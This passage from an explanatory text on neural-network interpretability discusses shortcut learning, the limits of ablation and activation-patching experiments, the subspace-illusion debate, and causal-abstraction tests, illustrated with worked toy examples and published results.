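Only the first result is clearly better than the shuffled masks. In the second row, the real mask is one standard deviation above the shuffled masks' average. On the X-rays, the real mask helped one network slightly and made the other slightly worse. Achara and colleagues didn't try it on their third dataset, brain scans, because they would have had to fit the mask to each patient's anatomy.

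The position of the cues plausibly explains the difference between faces and X-rays. In CelebA the faces are aligned, so hair and chin are always in about the same place, and one mask suits every picture. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which isn't always in the same position. Signs of a patient's sex may be spread over much of the picture, and a fixed mask can't separate them from the fluid where the two occupy the same positions.

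Achara and colleagues also tried erasing the attribute as a direction, but this had no effect on classification. Their probe results may help explain why. A linear probe could predict gender almost as well from the balanced CelebA model as from the most biased one (0.972 and 0.982, where 1 is perfect), so the presence of the information was a very weak indicator of whether the classifier relied on it.

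### Is a shortcut in one place?

Most of these corrections assume that a shortcut is located in a particular part of the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this assumption on four networks, each divided into six blocks of layers. They trained one version of each network on "clean" pictures, where the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and another on "skewed" pictures, where it nearly always does. They then trained mixed networks, in which some blocks learned from clean pictures and the others from skewed ones. All the blocks trained at the same time, so they could adapt to one another.

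One of their shortcuts was a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. In a small vision transformer called DeiT-Ti, learning from these pictures raised the error on clean test pictures from 3.4% to 17.5%. Two experiments show how much of this added error depends on a single block. In one, only that block learns from clean pictures, and the table gives the share of the added error that disappears. In the other, only that block learns from skewed pictures, and the table gives the share that appears:

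| Network | Removed by the best single clean block | Sum over six blocks | Caused by the worst single skewed block | Sum over six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 49% | 151% | 1% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 | 66% | 144% | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-11 | 53% | 108% | 10% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 76% | 136% | 2% | 3% |

No block accounts for the whole shortcut in either experiment, and Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning is distributed throughout the network. The table shows that one skewed block does almost no harm by itself, but one clean block can prevent half or more of the harm. The toy network that needed both of its grass units behaved the same way. A shortcut like this depends on several blocks working together, so it can be interrupted at more than one of them.

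On Waterbirds, the networks built up information about the background gradually over several blocks, and the last layer contributed almost nothing to this. But when the first five blocks had learned from skewed pictures and only the last layer learned from clean ones, 67% to 80% of the error added by skewed training disappeared. For ResNet-18, whose error was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, the error fell to about 7.5%. The features needed to recognise the birds were mostly still there, but the last layer had been giving them too little weight.

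### Why the findings don't conflict

A network can learn a shortcut across many layers but pass it to the label through only a small part of the network. Early layers may detect ripples and leaves, middle layers may combine these into water and forest, and the last layer may use water and forest to raise the scores of certain labels. Removing that last step stops the background from affecting the label, even though the earlier layers still detect it.

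Most of the successful corrections act this late in the model. Gandelsman and colleagues removed terms from CLIP's final sum, Hakemi and colleagues changed a weight into the last layer, and Achara and colleagues masked the last feature map. The critical neurons that You and colleagues found were spread over several earlier layers, and zeroing them had almost no effect on new pictures. In Joseph and colleagues' results, however, suppression worked best in the middle of the model.

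Tsoy and Konstantinov's mixed networks show how parts contribute when the other parts can adapt during training, whereas blocking shows what a trained network does without a part.

Their results give a reason to doubt that one blocking method will work everywhere. The dataset and the architecture mainly determined where information about a shortcut built up in the network. The corner digit appeared early, while the gender shortcut in CelebA appeared late. The chest X-ray results suggest that blocking a particular head or region may work against one shortcut but be useless against another.

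### What a better score leaves open

Removing a "locations" head could improve accuracy on the worst group for several reasons. The head might carry information about the background, as its name suggests. It might instead carry something that correlates with the background in these pictures, such as overall colour, since water scenes tend to be bluer. Or removing it might shift the predictions for every picture towards one label. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the head carries the cue it is named after.

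Waterbirds makes it easy to check the name, because an experimenter can paste the same bird onto either background. In the simple model from the start of the section, changing the background lowers the correct label's lead by 8 points, from 7 to −1. Blocking a component that carries the whole background effect should reduce this difference to 0, while changing the bird should matter as much as before. The experimenter could also recolour the backgrounds without changing what they show, to separate the effect of the scene from that of its colour.

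A comparison with random components is also necessary. For CLIP, this would mean repeatedly removing random, matched sets of heads from the same four layers. One or two repetitions aren't enough, because the worst-group accuracy of OSCAR's shuffled masks varied so much that a lucky mask could have been mistaken for an effective one. If the researcher uses worst-group accuracy to choose the components or the strength of the intervention, the random components should be tuned the same way.

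Retraining the last layer changes all of that layer's weights without identifying any of them as the carrier of the shortcut. On Waterbirds, it reached almost the same worst-group accuracy as Hakemi and colleagues' edit. High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that an experimenter has found the unit that carries the shortcut.

Finally, the experimenter should test pictures where the cue is useful. A seagull is usually near water, so a classifier that ignores this loses useful information. If a correction gave the ResNet-50 from the first table 93% accuracy in all four groups, its worst-group accuracy would rise by 57 points, but its average accuracy on pictures with the same mix as the training set would fall from 94% to 93%. The corrected network would be more accurate overall only if bird and background were mismatched in more than about 7% of pictures, assuming the proportions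 within the matched and mismatched groups stayed the same.

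## What can such an experiment establish?

Blocking a component can support claims of very different strength. Huang arranges these claims as a ladder, from correlation and decodability up to an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and finally a mechanistic role. Huang wrote it for attention heads and tasks, but it also suits components and cues. Here it is for unit A from the invented cow example, which an experimenter suspects of carrying the grass cue:

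| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: A is more active when there is grass | A's activity on pictures with and without grass | A may respond to something that often accompanies grass |
| Decodability: A's output reveals whether there is grass | A probe that is accurate on new pictures | Later layers may ignore the information |
| Effect: blocking A changes the cow score | A larger change than from blocking matched random units, on new pictures | The replacement value may disturb the network, or A may matter for everything |
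| Specificity: blocking A removes the influence of grass and little else | Image edits combined with blocking, and unrelated tasks as controls | A may do something more general that only the grass pictures happened to need |
| Role: A tells the later layers how much grass there is | Correct predictions about new interventions on A | A different account may make the same predictions |

An experimenter can establish correlation and decodability by observing the network, but the other claims require intervening on it. For example, a probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT, but erasing that information hardly affected the model's predictions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also divide interpretability methods into those that observe the network and those that intervene on it.

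Huang claims only that the five heads in GPT-2 small have an effect, because the evidence that they were specific to copying weakened in a larger run. The evidence for specificity is stronger for the 20 ski-resort units, but only for specificity to a class, not to a cue such as snow.

A component can pass a later test without passing an earlier one. In the radar model, the neurons that mattered most for reconstructing noisy scenes were not the ones that best indicated noise.

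### A transistor for Donkey Kong?

Even an effect that looks highly specific can give the wrong idea of what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this by applying the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early computers. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

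Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. In some cases only one game stopped, so a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

This conclusion is wrong because no part of the chip is dedicated to a game. Transistors form logic gates, and gates form circuits such as adders, which add binary digits. Each game is a program that uses these circuits in its own order. Suppose a transistor matters only when a sum produces a carry from one particular digit to the next, and of the three games, only Donkey Kong needs such a sum to start. Removing the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that needed the same sum would fail too, and the transistor could no longer be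 called a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording likewise expect their single-game results not to generalise to other games.

Better statistics wouldn't have prevented the mistake of treating a transistor as specific to one game. The simulated processor is deterministic, so the failures aren't random, and the other two games serve as control tasks. Even a double dissociation, in which one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, wouldn't show that either transistor's function is specific to a game. Specificity always depends on which alternatives the experimenter tested. If blocking a unit in an image classifier harms recognition of only "cow" among ten classes, the unit might detect large brown shapes, and adding "brown bear" as an eleventh class could reveal this.

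A label can also be narrower than the cue it describes. Geiger and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target, but saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. Similarly, a "grass" unit that responds to any fine green texture should have a broader name, and testing it on pictures of green carpets would reveal this.

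Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their experiment would have been more informative with a better-chosen task. A game uses many functions of the chip at once. If the processor had instead repeated a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors could have revealed more about what they do. For example, an experimenter might find that removing one transistor breaks only the sums that require a carry. They could then hypothesize that the transistor helps to carry, and use that hypothesis to predict failures in untested programs.

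This reply is more helpful for image classifiers than for brains. Jonas and Kording note that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to find behaviour that uses only one aspect of a brain. With a classifier, an experimenter can change the ground under a cow without changing the cow. The experimenter still has to think of the right hypothesis. An engineer studying an adder knows to look for a carry, but nobody has a list of the operations that a trained network performs.

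Jonas and Kording also argue that locating a function is not the same as understanding it. They describe a much stricter standard, which is to know a part's inputs, outputs and operation well enough to replace it with an artificial one. The hand-built curve detectors for InceptionV1 were an attempt to meet this kind of standard.

### The subspace illusion

Intervening on a direction can change the output in exactly the expected way even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The paper studies activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity from another input.

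Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units output $(x, 0, x)$, and the network's output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The input reaches the output only through unit 3. Unit 1 also carries the input, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. To patch a direction $v$ of length 1, the experimenter changes the activity $h$ to

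$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $h'$ is the activity on the other input. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the other input is 5:

| Patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2, both completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction midway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
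| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the midway direction works as well as patching unit 3. Unit 1 changes when the input changes, and the patch transfers part of that change to unit 2, which then affects the output. This pathway is inactive on every ordinary input.

Erasing a direction can mislead in the same way. If the input is 5 and the experimenter projects out the midway direction, the hidden units become (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output falls to 0. The experimenter could easily conclude that the network had been using this direction.

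Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. They looked for a direction that indicates which name comes first in the sentence. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended, but it doesn't check whether the model normally uses that direction.

They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% puts the wrong name ahead on average:

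| Patched | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% (the lead grew) |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The "disconnected part" is the part that can't affect the later computation, like unit 1 in the small example. It can be large in an MLP. This one computes 3,072 hidden numbers but outputs only 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output.

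If the direction is genuine, removing its disconnected part should make little difference. Doing so eliminated most of the effect in the MLP, which suggests an illusion, but little of it in the residual stream. Patching a direction inside the MLP also had a large effect although patching the whole MLP did not (first row of the table), which is another warning sign. The MLP could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

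### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction. Their example is unit 3 in the small network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, an increase one-fifth the size of the original effect.

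But this result depends on the length of the vector, which is about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the output rises to 5, so unit 3 passes the test after all.

The test is still useless in this small network because the midway direction passes it too. The output is a single number, so only one direction of hidden activity affects it. Removing the disconnected part turns both unit 3 and the midway direction into that direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the real and illusory pathways is artificial in this example, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer can swap their roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the activity of different components, so it is more meaningful there to ask whether the MLP carries the information.

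The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a proportional measure can exaggerate tiny effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead falls by about half, but the model's answer doesn't change.

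The original lead averaged about 3.5 points, so a reduction of nearly half is large. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Their measure therefore seems more informative here, for the same reason that log-probability is often better than accuracy in blocking experiments.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the other fact's answer, and would probably not work for any other pair. A fitted direction needs many training examples and a test on new ones.

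Despite the dispute, the two sides' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the names task, the direction they found in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases, while the one they found in the MLP did so in only 4%.

### Testing a causal model

To claim that a component has a certain role, an experimenter must predict more than the effect of blocking it. *Causal abstraction* compares the network with a simple causal model whose variables people can interpret. In an interchange intervention, as Geiger and colleagues call it, the experimenter runs the network on a base picture but gives one component the value it has on a source picture. The experimenter then makes the same change to the matching variable in the causal model and checks whether the network and the causal model give the same answer.

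Suppose the causal model answers "cow" only if there is both an animal and grass, and the experimenter matches its grass variable to unit A. The network's answers below are invented:

| Base picture | Source of A's value | Causal model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on beach | Empty pasture | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on pasture | Empty beach | Not cow | Cow |
| Empty beach | Cow on pasture | Not cow | Not cow |
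| Empty pasture | Cow on beach | Not cow | Not cow |

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[N_i = H_i],$$

where $N_i$ is the network's answer after swap $i$, $H_i$ is the causal model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Here it is 75%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, but the score means little unless readers know which swaps were tested. A network that recognised cows and ignored grass would give the same answers as in the table and also score 75%. According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test. Here, the experimenter should first compare the network's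 answers with the causal model's when nothing is swapped. For a cow on a beach, the causal model's output would be "not cow", while the network's would be "cow". The experimenter should also report how often the network's answer changes when the causal model predicts a change.

Even a score of 100% shows only that the causal model predicts the network's answers under the swaps tested. Two papers from 2025 show how much remains unknown even with such a score.

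### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

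The researchers looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then assigned a logical operation to each unit in a circuit, in every way consistent with its activity. The circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 matches with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

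When the researchers increased the width of the networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations.

Finding many different explanations that fit is much easier for these networks than for an image classifier. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation could fail on only a few inputs. But the problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

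Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve this, because a slightly larger circuit isn't necessarily wrong. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out and checking it against several criteria. For example, an experimenter could block a proposed circuit in one test and block everything else in another.

An experimenter who wants to weaken a shortcut can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of weakening it, even if several other explanations remain. But to claim to have found the algorithm that the network uses, the experimenter has to rule out those alternatives.

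### A flexible enough mapping fits anything

Before comparing a network with a causal model, researchers often transform a layer's activations so that a variable in that model can match a direction instead of a unit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task can be made to match any algorithm for that task.

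The proof's most important further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output. A complicated enough transformation can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead to the required output. In that case, the transformation performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

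In experiments, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the names task to language models that had received no training at all, with an interchange accuracy of 100%. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task. In another experiment, a small network compared two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs were equal or both unequal. With linear transformations, the accuracy for some variables was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so an experimenter might conclude that these variables were located in the earlier layers. With nonlinear transformations, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and the apparent location disappeared. (One algorithm stayed at about 50% with every transformation, perhaps because even the most flexible one they tried wasn't flexible enough.)

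Testing on new examples doesn't solve the problem, because Sutter and colleagues already measured accuracy on examples not used for training. The main remedy is to restrict the transformation. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-parameter language model had learned the names task. It also helps to fit the same transformation to an untrained copy of the network as a control. If it does just as well there, the result can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

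Blocking a single unit or head avoids this objection because it involves no fitted transformation. Blocking a direction involves a linear one. But a linear transformation may miss some concepts, since a network may represent them nonlinearly. Restricting the transformation to be linear also doesn't address the other problems, because the subspace illusion arises with linear directions, and Méloux and colleagues found their many explanations by matching algorithms to the units themselves.

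| Problem | Restriction that helps | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A patched direction works through an inactive pathway | Remove the disconnected part, and compare with patching the whole component | Real signals that normally cancel out can look the same |
| Several explanations pass the same test | Test more varied inputs, and block each circuit as well as keeping it | More than one explanation may still pass |
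| A flexible transformation matches any algorithm | Use units or linear directions, and compare with an untrained network | A concept that the network represents nonlinearly may go unnoticed |

### Causes in the network and causes in the world

All of these tests concern one trained network and one set of pictures. If the set contained only beach pictures, for example, unit A would seem not to matter. Another network with the same design and accuracy may represent grass in different units, or not use grass at all. Repeating the experiment on several networks can show whether a finding is typical of a training method.

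Blocking also cannot show what causes something in the world. In the chest X-ray example, a tube often indicates a collapsed lung. If blocking a "tube" unit lowers the score for this diagnosis, and the other controls succeed, the tube is a cause of the network's prediction. In the patient, though, the lung collapses first, and doctors insert the tube because of it.

The network could learn this backwards relationship because training rewards any cue that predicts the label, whether the cue causes the condition, results from it, or shares a cause with it. Grass, for example, predicts the label "cow" because farmers keep cows on pasture and photographers take pictures of them there. An experiment inside the network can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't change the animals, the patients or the people who label the pictures.
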